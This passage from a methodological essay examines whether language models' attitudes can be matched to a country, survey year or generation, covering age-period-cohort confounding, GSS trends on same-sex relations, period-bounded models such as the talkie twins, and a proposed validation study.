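For a model's own answers, the researcher can search for the country and year together. That means calculating the average distance from the model to every country in every wave, over all the questions, and finding the smallest. For an estimate of a named country, it is more useful to split the model's error into a part due to time and a part due to region. For each question q:

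model's answer − latest survey = y × s + w × r + remaining error

Here s is how much the country's answer to question q changed per year, and r is how far the other region's latest answer is from the country's. Linear regression across the questions estimates y, the number of years the model is ahead (or behind, if y is negative), and w, the other region's weight in the model's answers. In the last row of the table, the model's errors are 0.07 and 0.14. The regression gives y = 0 and w = 0.35, so the model's answers are up to date but shifted about a third of the way from the country's toward Sweden's.

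This works only if changes over time and differences between regions follow different patterns across the questions. If Sweden is ahead of the United States on every question by exactly 27 years of American change, no amount of data can separate y from w. Jackson and Medvedev found that two underlying dimensions accounted for about 81% of the differences between countries on their 40 questions, so they provide far fewer than 40 independent pieces of evidence. Resampling whole questions would show how uncertain y and w are. If the intervals are wide and higher estimates of y come with lower estimates of w, the data cannot separate era from region.

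The Inglehart–Welzel map is a poor tool for telling an era from a region because it reduces each country to two numbers. Daryani and colleagues place 134 combinations of country and wave in a space about 1.4 units across. If those points were scattered at random, the average distance from any spot on the map to the nearest point would be about 0.06 units. If each country's waves all sat in one place, it would be about 0.11. (Neither estimate is from the paper.) The models were 0.15 to 0.24 units from the right country's latest survey, so another country's wave will often be closer by chance.

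Averages over countries still need the same countries in every wave. One of the analyses by Jackson and Medvedev had data from 11 countries in the first wave and 52 in the seventh. To check that changes in the sample had not caused the divergence in values, they repeated their main analysis on 33 countries with data from the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s. Values again differed more between countries in the two later decades than in the 1990s. However, only 18 countries took part in at least five waves, and a date based on them may not hold elsewhere.

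Whatever the method, it helps to publish the closest matches across all countries and years, along with the date for the chosen country. None of the three era-matching studies seems to have done this. If a model's estimate for the United States is closer to Sweden in 2006 than to any American survey, readers should know that before they accept an American date. The list should include every country and year whose distance from the model's estimate is within sampling error of the smallest distance. It should also show how close each is to the world average, because countries near the average will match many models for reasons unrelated to place or time.

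The European Social Survey would suit this kind of test because it has asked the same core questions since 2002, and Wightman and colleagues have published the code they used to compare models with the latest round. Extending that comparison to earlier rounds would show whether the models' attitudes are closest to those of Swedes today, those of Swedes twenty years ago, or a mixture never found in any one country.

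## Telling an era from a generation

Even when a model is compared with a single country, its era can be hard to identify, because people of different ages in one survey can disagree as much as whole publics surveyed decades apart. In an invented example, approval of a policy rises from 40% in 2000 to 55% in 2020, when it is 70% among young adults and 40% among older ones. A model with 40% approval matches both the whole public of 2000 and the older adults of 2020. A model with 70% approval matches the young adults of 2020 or, if approval keeps rising by 0.75 points a year, the whole public of 2040.

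### Age, period and cohort

Three kinds of effect could produce these differences. An age effect comes with getting older, whatever the year. A period effect, which a war or a court ruling might cause, reaches people of all ages at about the same time. A cohort effect is a lasting difference between people born at different times, often because they grew up in different conditions.

The three are hard to separate because the survey year always equals birth year plus age. Suppose approval is one point higher for each later year of birth and nothing else matters. The same answers would appear if approval rose by one point every calendar year and fell by one point with every year of age. Both accounts give identical figures for every age group in every survey, so more data would not help. In general, for any number k:

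k × age + k × birth year − k × survey year = 0

Because age plus birth year equals survey year, a researcher can add k points per year of age and per year of birth, subtract k points per survey year, and fit the data exactly as well. Choosing between these explanations requires an assumption from outside the survey, such as that ageing has no effect.

This ambiguity affects steady trends, but a sudden change in a trend can still hint at its cause. Attitudes should shift at the same age in each cohort if ageing is the cause, and in the same year across cohorts if events are. Downey found in *The Remarkable Decline of Homophobia* that Americans born in the 1940s and 1950s hardly changed their views on same-sex relations before 1990 and became more accepting afterwards, which suggests a period effect.

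A single survey can't even separate the effects of age and cohort. Nearly everyone aged 25 in 2018 was born in 1992 or 1993, so a difference between younger and older respondents could come from their age or their cohort.

### How a national figure moves

National opinion can change because people change their minds or because younger cohorts replace older ones. Rosenfeld points out in *Moving a Mountain* that replacement is slow by nature, since it depends on older generations ageing and dying.

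The General Social Survey (GSS) has asked about "sexual relations between two adults of the same sex" since 1973. The shares below come from the answer counts in its *homosex* entry. They are unweighted and leave out people who did not choose one of the four options.

| Year | Not wrong at all | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1973 | 11.2% | 74.3% |
| 1990 | 12.8% | 76.3% |
| 2000 | 28.8% | 58.8% |
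| 2010 | 42.4% | 45.4% |
| 2018 | 56.6% | 33.4% |
| 2021 | 62.1% | 26.5% |
| 2022 | 61.2% | 28.5% |

*Can Language Models Forecast Human Value Evolution?* (Ghenis, 2026) reports that the share answering "not wrong at all" fell to 54.7% in 2024. New survey methods may explain part of the fall, but other polls moved the same way. Gallup (2026) found support for legal same-sex marriage six points below its 2022 and 2023 peak. Extending the earlier trend would have given a badly wrong figure for 2024. When Ghenis gave GPT-4o the results up to 2021, it forecast 69%.

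Kranjac and Wagmiller (2021), in *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships*, split the rise up to 2018 into its two sources. They used a regression to estimate how acceptance varied with survey year and with birth year, then calculated:

change within cohorts = survey-year slope × length of the period

cohort replacement = birth-year slope × rise in the average birth year

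From 1973 to 2018, the first slope was 0.60 points per survey year, or about 27 points over 45 years. The second was 0.42 points per birth year. The average respondent in 2018 was born about 41 years later than the average respondent in 1973, so the second slope adds about 17 points.

| Period | Total rise in points | Change within cohorts | Cohort replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1973–2018 | 47.0 | 27.2 | 17.4 |
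| 1973–1991 | 3.5 | −4.6 | 4.8 |
| 1991–2002 | 16.9 | 9.6 | 4.9 |
| 2002–2018 | 26.6 | 21.0 | 8.2 |

The parts don't add up exactly because the method fits straight lines to curved trends. Between 1973 and 1991 the national figure barely moved because more accepting cohorts were entering the survey while existing cohorts became less accepting, and the two changes cancelled out.

This calculation measures how much cohorts changed but not why, and Kranjac and Wagmiller say it leaves the age-period-cohort problem unsolved. If each extra year of age lowered acceptance by 0.2 points, the same regression would imply a period effect of 0.80 points a year instead of 0.60, and a cohort effect of 0.22 points per birth year instead of 0.42. The survey answers fit both sets of effects equally well.

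Other analyses of the same question weigh cohort and period effects differently. Downey used a logistic model for 1987 to 2018, when acceptance rose by about 46 points. In that model, the rise would have been about 29 points without a cohort effect and about 12 without a period effect. By contrast, Hout (2020), in *A New Compendium of Trends in the General Social Survey, 1972–2018*, found that cohort differences on this question were larger than the period trend, as they were for 69% of the repeated items he examined.

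These results are compatible because they measure different things. Hout's statistic is based on how much of the variation between respondents each factor accounts for. People born in 1900 and people born in 1990 can be very far apart, but the national average moves only as fast as later generations replace earlier ones. Hout's figure is more worrying for dating a model, because it means that on most repeated GSS questions, an answer depends more on when the person was born than on when the interview took place.

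### How often people change their minds

Between 2006 and 2014 the GSS also ran panels, interviewing the same people three times over four years. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, used these panels to test 183 measures of attitudes and behaviour. If people had changed their minds, their second answer should predict their third better than their first does. If their answers only varied around a settled view, the first two should predict the third equally well.

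About 40% of the measures showed no sign of lasting change, and for most of them less than 1% of the sample seemed to have changed for good. One question asked whether abortion should be legal after rape. Of 2,259 people, 257 gave a different answer the second time, and 147 of those kept it the third time. Random variation in answers would have produced about 129, so there is evidence of lasting change for only about 18 people.

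Gay rights were an exception, since all six questions on the subject showed lasting change. Marijuana is harder to interpret. Kiley and Vaisey attribute the growth in support for legalisation mainly to cohort replacement, while Hout calls the rise from 36% to 65% between 2006 and 2018 mainly a period effect. The findings may conflict because Kiley and Vaisey's test, as they acknowledge, compares people with one another and so misses a shift that moves everyone in the same direction by the same amount.

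Later work supports the view that people's attitudes are stable, though not unanimously. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* covers 609 items from seven surveys in five countries and finds that personal change is common but generally small. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) uses six long-running panels and argues that short panels can miss the changes that follow major life events.

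Matching a model to an era is harder when people keep their views as they age, because older people today then answer much like an old survey wave. Questions on which many people changed their minds are more useful, because older people today no longer answer them as they once did.

### One survey can match many years

On same-sex relations, the answers of different groups in the 2024 survey resemble those of the whole public in very different years. The next table lists the group figures from Ghenis and the nearest year in the GSS series for each. The year matches are not from Ghenis, and the group figures appear to be unweighted.

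| Group in 2024 | Not wrong at all | Nearest year for the whole public |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 18–29 | 69% | Above every year |
| Aged 30–44 | 61% | 2022 |
| Aged 45–64 | 51% | 2016 |
| Aged 65 and over | 45% | 2012 |
| Democrats | 71% | Above every year |
| Independents | 57% | 2018 |
| Republicans | 36% | 2008 |
| Lowest-income quarter | 43% | 2010 |
| Highest-income quarter | 67% | Above every year |

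A model that answered exactly like Americans over 65 in 2024 would seem twelve years out of date. One that answered like Republicans would seem sixteen years out of date, so politics can distort the estimated date more than age does.

Education can have a similar effect. *Cohort Changes in the Social Distribution of Tolerant Sexual Attitudes* (2016) argues that people of high social status adopt tolerant sexual attitudes first and that others follow. If so, graduates at any given time resemble the public of a later year. Recent polling only partly fits this pattern. Gallup (2025) found that 71% of college graduates considered same-sex relations morally acceptable, but people with some college education (58%) were slightly less accepting than those who had not gone beyond high school (61%).

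These gaps matter because the people who rate answers during a model's later training may differ from the public in age, education and politics. If a company's raters were mostly young graduates who voted Democratic, their ratings could push a model's answers to this question past the public's in any survey year, even though the raters all held present-day views. This may have happened to the OpenAI model that Santurkar and colleagues found was closer to liberals after training on human feedback. A different set of raters could just as easily make a model's answers resemble those of an earlier era.

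### The lean towards younger people

Liu, Maturi and colleagues (2024) tested which age group models resemble in *The Generation Gap*. They asked six models, including GPT-3.5-Turbo, Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B, 249 questions from wave 7 of the World Values Survey. The models date from 2023 or earlier, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

The researchers sorted the questions into 13 categories, such as religious values and political culture. Within each category, they used a statistical method to compress the answers into three numbers, both for the model and for each of six age groups in 62 countries. They then ranked each country's age groups from nearest to furthest from the model and checked whether the rank rose steadily with age.

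In the United States and China, the models were closer to younger people in most categories, although happiness and well-being was an exception. The pattern was weaker in Ethiopia and Nigeria. For the United States, all six models showed a statistically significant trend with age, in one direction or the other, on security and on ethical values. Only one did on science and technology, and only one on post-materialism. Of the 78 combinations of model and category, 46 passed the study's lenient threshold of p < 0.1, compared with about 8 that would be expected to pass by chance.

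The models answered each question in eight versions, which differed in details such as numbering and the order of the prompt's parts, and their answers were inconsistent on 56.3% of the questions. Liu, Maturi and colleagues justify averaging the eight answers by pointing out that, on 95.5% of the questions, more than half of the answers fell on the most common option or one next to it. But one step on a four-option question is a third of the scale, which is a large error for a study of differences between age groups.

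Ranks also don't show how far the model is from the nearest group. A model can be much less religious than every age group and still count as leaning young, because the young are the least religious of the six. Evenly spread answers could also make a model appear to lean young, just as they may have caused the poor match with older people in the Pew data. *The Generation Gap* does not report a check for this.

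The study's main limitation for era-matching is that it used only one wave. Its results could mean that models resemble young people of any generation, people born recently, or the whole public of a later year. Daryani and colleagues found that newer models lean towards self-expression, which could have a similar cause if those models represented each country's population as younger than it is.

When the prompt gave ChatGPT an American identity and an age range, its answers came no closer to those of that age group in 8 of the 13 categories. A researcher therefore cannot separate age from era just by asking a model to answer as a 70-year-old.

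Age and education may also matter less than nationality, as the comparison with the European Social Survey suggested.

### Questions that tell the explanations apart

The model in the opening example answered 70%, which fits both today's young people and the public of 2040. Questions where the age gap and the trend differ can separate the two. Question A below is the opening example, and the others are also invented.

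| | Public in 2000 | Public in 2020 | Young people in 2020 | A model that resembles the young | A model 20 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question A | 40% | 55% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Question B | 40% | 55% | 55% | 55% | 70% |
| Question C | 50% | 50% | 65% | 65% | 50% |

On question B, people of all ages changed their answers together, so young people do not stand out. Young and old people answer question C differently, but the national figure has not changed.

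Hout lists several GSS questions on which the period trend was larger than the cohort differences, as in question B. They include confidence in the press and in Congress, taxes on the rich, and spending on weapons and space. Confidence in Congress is a poor choice for recent years because NORC flagged it as sensitive to the survey method. By contrast, answers to questions about gender roles and about free speech for atheists and communists changed mostly through new cohorts, so a date based only on those questions could easily reflect a generation rather than an era.

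The regression for separating a country from a year can also separate an era from a generation. The researcher replaces the gap between two countries with the gap between young people and the whole public, and can add similar terms for graduates or for supporters of one party. These gaps often follow similar patterns across questions, so the estimates may be imprecise.

### Matching cells instead of whole waves

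A more detailed method compares the model with cells, which are groups of respondents who share a survey year, a span of birth years and a level of education. One cell might be graduates born in the 1960s who answered in 2018. The researcher calculates how far the model's answers are from each cell's across all the questions, then looks at which cells are closest.

The model resembles a generation if the closest cells follow the same birth years from one survey to the next, and a stage of life if they contain people of the same age each time. A model that resembles the public of a particular year may not fit any single cell well, so the comparison must also include whole waves. Sampling error makes small groups look further from the model than they are, so the researcher can keep the comparison fair by drawing random samples from each wave that are no larger than the cells.

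Dividing respondents by both cohort and education quickly makes the cells too small. In 2022, 2,249 people gave one of the four answers to the GSS question on same-sex relations. Six cohorts and two levels of education would divide them into 12 cells of about 187 people, each with a margin of error of about 7 points even in a simple random sample. Combining the 2021 and 2022 rounds reduces that margin to about 5 points. For 1990 the margin would be more than 11 points. It would be nearly 11 points for a WVS country with 1,000 respondents, so it may be better to use three wide cohorts there and ignore education.

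Reweighting every wave to one fixed population also helps. Suppose 60% of graduates and 40% of other people support a policy in both 2000 and 2020, while the share of graduates grows from 25% to 40%. National support rises from 45% to 48% although neither group has changed its view. Reweighting the 2000 sample to the educational mix of 2020 raises its figure to 48%, and the apparent trend disappears.

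The weights that come with the data make each survey representative of its own time, so they preserve the changes that a fixed population mix is meant to remove. NORC's *America's Social Mirror* (2025) explains that the 2024 weights, for example, match the sample to census figures for education, age, race and region.

Such reweighting can remove a substantial part of the generation gap. When Kranjac and Wagmiller controlled for race, family structure, region, education, political views and religious attendance, the estimated effect of cohort replacement from 1973 to 2018 fell by 46%, while change within cohorts was hardly affected. Some of these characteristics, such as religious attendance, may be part of how one generation differs from another, so controlling for them can remove some of the real cohort effect.

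Reweighting by age cannot hold generations constant, because the 30-year-olds of 1990 and those of 2022 were born 32 years apart. To hold them constant, the researcher has to keep only the cohorts that appear in both surveys. People born from 1940 to 1972, for example, were about 18 to 50 in 1990 and 50 to 82 in 2022. The researcher then gives each birth year the same weight in both surveys and compares the model with each survey again. If the model is still closest to 1990, its answers resemble those these cohorts gave when they were younger more than those they gave in 2022.

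## Testing the method on models whose period is known

Nobody knows which year an ordinary model's attitudes should match, because its training text spans many years. Researchers can instead check the method on period-bounded models, which are trained only on text written before a set date. If the method works, it should place a model trained on old text in an earlier era than a similar model trained on recent text.

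Researchers have tested a different dating method this way. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) inferred a model's "current year" from the verb tenses it associates with different years, then compared it with the date the model's training text ended. Across 13 models, the two differed by 0.85 years on average. No published study seems to have done the same with survey questions about attitudes.

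### A model from 1930 and its modern twin

The most suitable pair of models comes from the talkie project. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained talkie-1930-13b, a 13-billion-parameter model, on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and case law. They also trained a twin on FineWeb, a collection of modern web text, using the same design and amount of computation. The twin's model card, talkie-lm's *talkie-web-13b-base*, lists controlled comparisons as the twin's purpose.

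The twins differ in more than the age of their text. Everything from before 1931 had to be transcribed from paper, and the transcription software made frequent errors. In controlled experiments, models trained on software transcriptions achieved 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple cleaning raised this to 70%. Talkie also does worse than its twin on standard tests, although leaving out questions anachronistic for 1930 roughly halves the gap. A difference between the twins' survey answers could therefore come from transcription errors or subject matter rather than attitudes.

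The filters also missed some later text, so Talkie can give a little information about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. This should make the twins more alike, which is more likely to hide a real difference than to create a false one.

The chat version of talkie has a more serious problem because modern models were used to train it. Levine and colleagues first tuned it on old reference works such as etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides and cookbooks. They then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge its replies and trained it towards the preferred ones. Finally, they trained it on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. They acknowledge that this feedback inevitably makes talkie's behaviour anachronistic, and it may also have brought in modern attitudes. talkie-lm released the twin only as a base model, with pretraining but no chat tuning, so a fair comparison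 has to use the base version of talkie too.

It is also unclear which year talkie's attitudes should match. In *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, the historian Benjamin Breen (2026) asked 100 instances of the chat version what year it was, and the median answer was around 1860. He thinks the etiquette manuals pulled its conversation towards the Victorian period, while the base model has good knowledge of the 1920s. The end of 1930 is therefore only the latest date talkie's attitudes should match, and the average date of its text would be a better prediction.

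### Moral questions for a model from before 1931

The study closest to a survey test is *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wanted to know whether talking to talkie would change how people see the past, so they needed moral questions that made sense in both 1930 and 2026. They chose 12 from about 420 candidate wordings and another 44 GSS questions. Eight came from Gallup polls first fielded between 1936 and 1969, and four came from the GSS.

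The questions covered married women's paid work, contraception, abortion, euthanasia, capital punishment, the physical discipline of children, interracial marriage, sex before marriage, same-sex relations, homosexual teachers, women in high political office and police permits for guns. Yakura and colleagues turned each question into an unfinished sentence and asked the model to complete it with a one-word judgement. They then asked for a short reason. They did this 25 times per question with some randomness and once without.

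Talkie and GPT-5.5, the modern model used for comparison, took opposite sides on 10 of the 12 questions. The difference on these topics is large, but the researchers had deliberately chosen contested ones. GPT-5.5 avoided taking a side in 94 of 300 initial answers, so the researchers made it choose between a positive and a negative judgement, which they did not do with talkie.

Yakura and colleagues also compared talkie's usual answer to each of the eight Gallup questions with the majority view in the oldest available poll. The two agreed on five. Choosing sides at random would produce five or more matches 36% of the time, so this is very weak evidence that talkie reproduces the public opinion of its period. Some of those polls also took place decades after 1930.

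These results can't date talkie's attitudes, because they show only which side its answers usually favor, and 25 answers per question are too few for a reliable distribution. The paper also describes the model as instruction-tuned in one appendix and as having no instruction tuning in another, so it is unclear which version produced the results.

The main experiment measured people's attitudes. The researchers randomly assigned 240 adults in the United States and Britain to talkie or GPT-5.5. Participants chatted with their assigned model and tried to predict its judgement and reason on four of the 12 questions. Before and after doing this, they rated from 1 to 7 how much people today, 20 years ago and 100 years ago valued being kind, honest, nice and good.

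| | Talkie (121 people) | GPT-5.5 (119 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of people 100 years ago, before | 5.49 | 5.54 |
| Rating of people 100 years ago, after | 4.66 | 5.39 |
| Today's rating minus that rating, before | −0.80 | −0.61 |
| Today's rating minus that rating, after | 0.07 | −0.54 |

At first, both groups thought people had become less moral over the past century. On average, that belief disappeared in the talkie group and hardly changed in the other. The two changes differed by 0.79 points, with a 95% interval from 0.44 to 1.15. Talkie users were also more likely to report that the conversation had changed how they saw the past and present, but not significantly more likely to report reconsidering their own values.

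Participants evidently found Talkie's replies different from modern ones, but they also knew they were talking to a historical model, which may have affected their ratings. Yakura and colleagues suggest the web-trained twin as a closer comparison for future work.

### Training one model on each decade's novels

Another way to get a model with a known period is to train a modern model further on text from one decade. Madhusudan, Morabito and colleagues (2025) did this in *Fine-Tuned LLMs are "Time Capsules" for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books*, using 593 novels, nearly all bestsellers, from 1950 to 2019. They made seven versions each of Llama 3 70B, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Mixtral 8x7B, one per decade. Each version completed sentences that named no year, such as one about the chief executive of a company where the narrator has an interview. GPT-4 then sorted 50 completions per sentence.

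The table shows how often Llama 3 made the chief executive a man or a woman and how often it gave an engaged woman a same-sex partner. The first two columns don't add up to 100% because many completions did not indicate a gender.

| Decade of the novels | Chief executive is a man | Chief executive is a woman | Same-sex partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 60% | 8% | 2% |
| 1960s | 50% | 4% | 0% |
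| 1970s | 62% | 8% | 0% |
| 1980s | 62% | 4% | 0% |
| 1990s | 36% | 12% | 6% |
| 2000s | 36% | 12% | 10% |
| 2010s | 42% | 22% | 12% |

The share of completions with a male chief executive fell from 60% in the 1950s version to 42% in the 2010s version. With 50 completions per decade, the margin of error for that difference is about 19 points, so chance could explain it. The evidence is stronger among completions that specified a gender, where the male share fell from 88% (30 of 34) to 64% (21 of 33).

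The sentences were the same for every decade, so the novels probably caused most of the larger differences. Some changes don't fit a general story of progress. For example, the share of completions that made a mathematician Black fell from 28% to 6%. A model that had only learned to make older decades sound more prejudiced probably wouldn't produce that drop.

These differences allow only coarse dating, though. The 1950s, 1970s and 1980s versions gave almost the same answers about chief executives, so this question could at most separate the decades before 1990 from those after. The completions show how a model portrays people, and nobody has compared them with survey answers from the same decades. Putting GSS questions to the seven versions would be an easy extra test of era-matching, although each version would still contain everything the original model had learned from modern text.

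### Film characters and real Americans

*Narrative Sharpens Gender Gaps* (Chi, Jamalova and colleagues, 2026) directly compared fiction with survey answers and found that fiction was a poor guide to public opinion. A language model summarised the dialogue and actions of 734 characters from the scripts of 160 American films released between 1990 and 2019. GPT-5-mini then answered three WVS questions as each character: whether men should have priority when jobs are scarce, whether men make better political leaders, and whether university matters more for boys.

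Female characters rejected these statements much more strongly than male characters, although the prompt did not state the character's gender. Among real Americans in the WVS, the gap between men and women was modest and fairly stable. The characters' average answers also varied more from decade to decade than the public's, without a reliable trend. They were more egalitarian than the public's on leadership and university, but less so on jobs.

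Matching these characters to survey waves would therefore give different dates for different questions. The films may partly explain this, since writers often give heroes and villains opposing values. GPT-5-mini's modern training text may also have affected the answers, and Chi and colleagues did not test how much of each answer came from the script. The study shows that a model given material from the 1990s doesn't necessarily answer like the public of that decade, even when the prompt includes the film's release year.

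### Whether a modern model can imitate an old one

Prompting a modern model to answer as if the year were 1930 would be a much easier way to validate era-matching, but it would work only if the information about later years in its training data didn't affect its answers.

Early tests were discouraging. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) asked GPT-4o to continue passages from books published between 1905 and 1914. A second model, trained to estimate publication dates, then estimated the dates of the continuations. The table shows the Jensen–Shannon divergence between these estimates and those for real passages. Lower values mean a closer match.

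| Source of the continuation | Divergence from real passages |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, given one example | 0.310 |
| GPT-4o, given 20 examples | 0.350 |
| GPT-1914, trained only on books from 1880 to 1914 | 0.006 |
| GPT-4o-mini, tuned on about 2,000 period passages | 0.002 |

People could still tell the tuned model's answers from real passages, even though tuning had seemed to solve the problem. In a separate test, experts saw a real passage alongside three model answers and had to pick the real one. They chose correctly 56% of the time, picked the tuned model's answer 30% of the time, and picked the original GPT-4o's answer only 10% of the time.

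Newer models imitate period style far better. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 866 questions from 187 texts published between 1831 and 1930. When GPT-6 Astra wrote its own answers, an automated judge dated them with an average error of only four years. On questions that required writing from a particular social perspective, the model scored 71.4, compared with an average of 90 for real period answers. The remaining faults were often exaggerations, such as too many "thees" and "thous" or women who were too pious.

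If a modern model imitating 1930 exaggerated the period's attitudes, its answers would look older than 1930. But models asked to estimate survey percentages tend to adjust too little for the year named in the prompt. Either error makes imitation unsuitable for checking a dating method, because a wrong date could come from the method or from the imitation.

*Chronologic* also contains what seems to be the only published comparison of the talkie twins on period text. Each base model chose among a real period answer and several wrong or anachronistic ones by selecting the answer to which it assigned the highest probability.

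| | Missing words and sentences | Writing in a period context | Knowledge and inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie, text before 1931 | 39.5% | 24.9% | 44.0% |
| Twin, modern web text | 18.2% | 13.6% | 34.1% |

Talkie did better on all three, so its training text clearly affected its results. But Underwood, Qiu and colleagues point out that style can determine which of two long answers is more probable. A model can assign a higher probability to old-fashioned sentences even if its attitudes don't resemble those of the people who wrote them.

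### What old text cannot provide

Even a perfect model of old text would not represent the public of its time, because people who could write and publish were better educated than most, and libraries preserved only some of their work. When Breen asked 70 instances of talkie about themselves, the answers described mostly men, often in London, with jobs such as physician or journalist. This makes it hard to compare talkie with American surveys, because its answers could reflect Britain or the professional classes as well as an earlier time.

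There is also no survey from talkie's own period. Igo's *A Gold Mine and a Tool for Democracy* dates the arrival of "scientific" opinion polls in the United States to 1936, and the GSS and the WVS came decades later. If talkie matches the first GSS round, it may be only because no older round is available. A test can therefore check whether the method dates talkie earlier than its twin, but not whether it dates talkie to the right year.

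Small models also follow instructions poorly. Yakura and colleagues found that when they asked talkie to avoid circular reasoning, its answers repeated words from the instruction and the reasoning stayed circular. Asking such a model for percentages that add up to 100 would probably produce nonsense. Researchers can avoid this problem by using the probabilities the model assigns to different answers. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (2025) scored models this way on moral questions from the WVS.

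### A validation study with the twins

No one has run the study proposed here. It would use the base versions of both talkie models and about 60 GSS questions. Public opinion should have changed steadily on 40 of them and hardly at all on the other 20. All the questions should ask for a judgement and make sense to someone in 1930, two of the rules that Yakura and colleagues used. The human answers should stop at 2018, before the GSS moved to the web.

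The 40 changing questions should include as many as possible on which the public became stricter. The researchers should also check early Gallup polls, where these exist, for questions on which opinion moved one way between the 1930s and the 1970s and then turned back. Those questions are unsuitable because the method would not necessarily date talkie earlier.

Each prompt would be an unfinished sentence with no year, such as "Sexual relations before marriage are". The researchers would calculate how probable the model considers each of the survey's answer options as an ending. Some endings are simply more common in old or modern English, whatever the topic, so the score needs a correction:

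score = log P(option after the question) − log P(option after a neutral sentence)

The neutral sentence could be "These things are". Applying a softmax to the scores gives a probability distribution. Averaging over five wordings of each question would reduce the effect of any single wording.

The researchers would then place each model on the public's trend, allowing dates before the first survey or after the last. Suppose the public's average answer on a four-point scale rose steadily from 1.6 in 1973 to 2.8 in 2018. If talkie's average is 1.9 and its twin's is 2.5, talkie would be dated to about 1984 and the twin to about 2007. The order is right, but 1984 is more than fifty years after talkie's text ends. Such a result would support using the method to rank models, but it would also show that the estimated years are unreliable.

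Talkie is predicted to come out earlier on at least 26 of the 40 changing questions. If the order were random and the questions independent, this would happen about 4% of the time. The researchers should also check whether the result holds when they resample whole topics.

A difference in the predicted direction could still have other causes, which is why the study needs all three kinds of question.

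| Public opinion since the 1970s | If the method dates attitudes | If talkie only gives stricter answers | If talkie only gives more even answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Became more permissive | Talkie earlier | Talkie earlier | Depends on when the public was most divided |
| Became stricter | Talkie earlier | Talkie later | Depends on when the public was most divided |
| Hardly changed | Little difference | Talkie stricter | Talkie more even |

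It would count against the method if talkie came out earlier than its twin on fewer than 26 questions, or only on those where the public became more permissive. An equally large difference between the twins on the 20 stable questions would also count against it, because something other than the trend in public opinion would then probably be causing the difference. The surveys show only that opinion on these questions was stable after the 1970s, so earlier writers could have held different views on a few of them, but probably not on most.

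If the test fails, either the method or the models could be at fault. Researchers can check which by measuring how probable descriptions of historical events are under each model. Levine and colleagues did this for talkie with nearly 5,000 events from *The New York Times*, and found that later events were less probable under the model, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s. If the twins differ clearly on events but not on attitudes, the failure counts against era-matching, at least when it relies on answer probabilities.

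### Models that stop inside the survey period

The talkie twins are so far apart in time that even a crude method might put them in the right order. Published claims about lag concern differences of only a few years, so they need a finer test. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) lists several families of models that could provide one. Some have a separate model for each cutoff year between 2000 and 2024, which overlaps with the last four completed waves of the WVS and many rounds of the GSS. Another family, Ranke-4B, has cutoffs between 1913 and 1946, so its last models overlap with the first decade of polling.

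Luo and colleagues also show how to make a chat version without a modern judge. They trained their own model, TypewriterLM, on text published between 1700 and 1913, then tuned it on replies that contained only words from the historical source passages, apart from a short list of function words. Modern software helped select the examples but added no vocabulary to the replies. The same approach could make the models with later cutoffs easier to question.

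With a family of yearly models, researchers could plot each model's matched year against the year its training text ends. A flat line would mean that the method cannot detect a change of up to 24 years in the training text. Even a perfect method could give a slope below 1, because later models may also be trained on the earlier text. If the text were spread evenly from a fixed starting year to the cutoff, its average date would move by half a year for each year added, so the expected slope would be 0.5.

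The researchers should therefore compare the matched years with the average date of each model's text. If models whose text centres on 2015 consistently match 2008, the method itself may be producing the seven-year lag, or the people who wrote the text may have held older views than the public. Repeating the test with text from different kinds of writers would help to distinguish between these explanations. The largest of these models have only four billion parameters, so any error might be a different size in the much larger models that people use.
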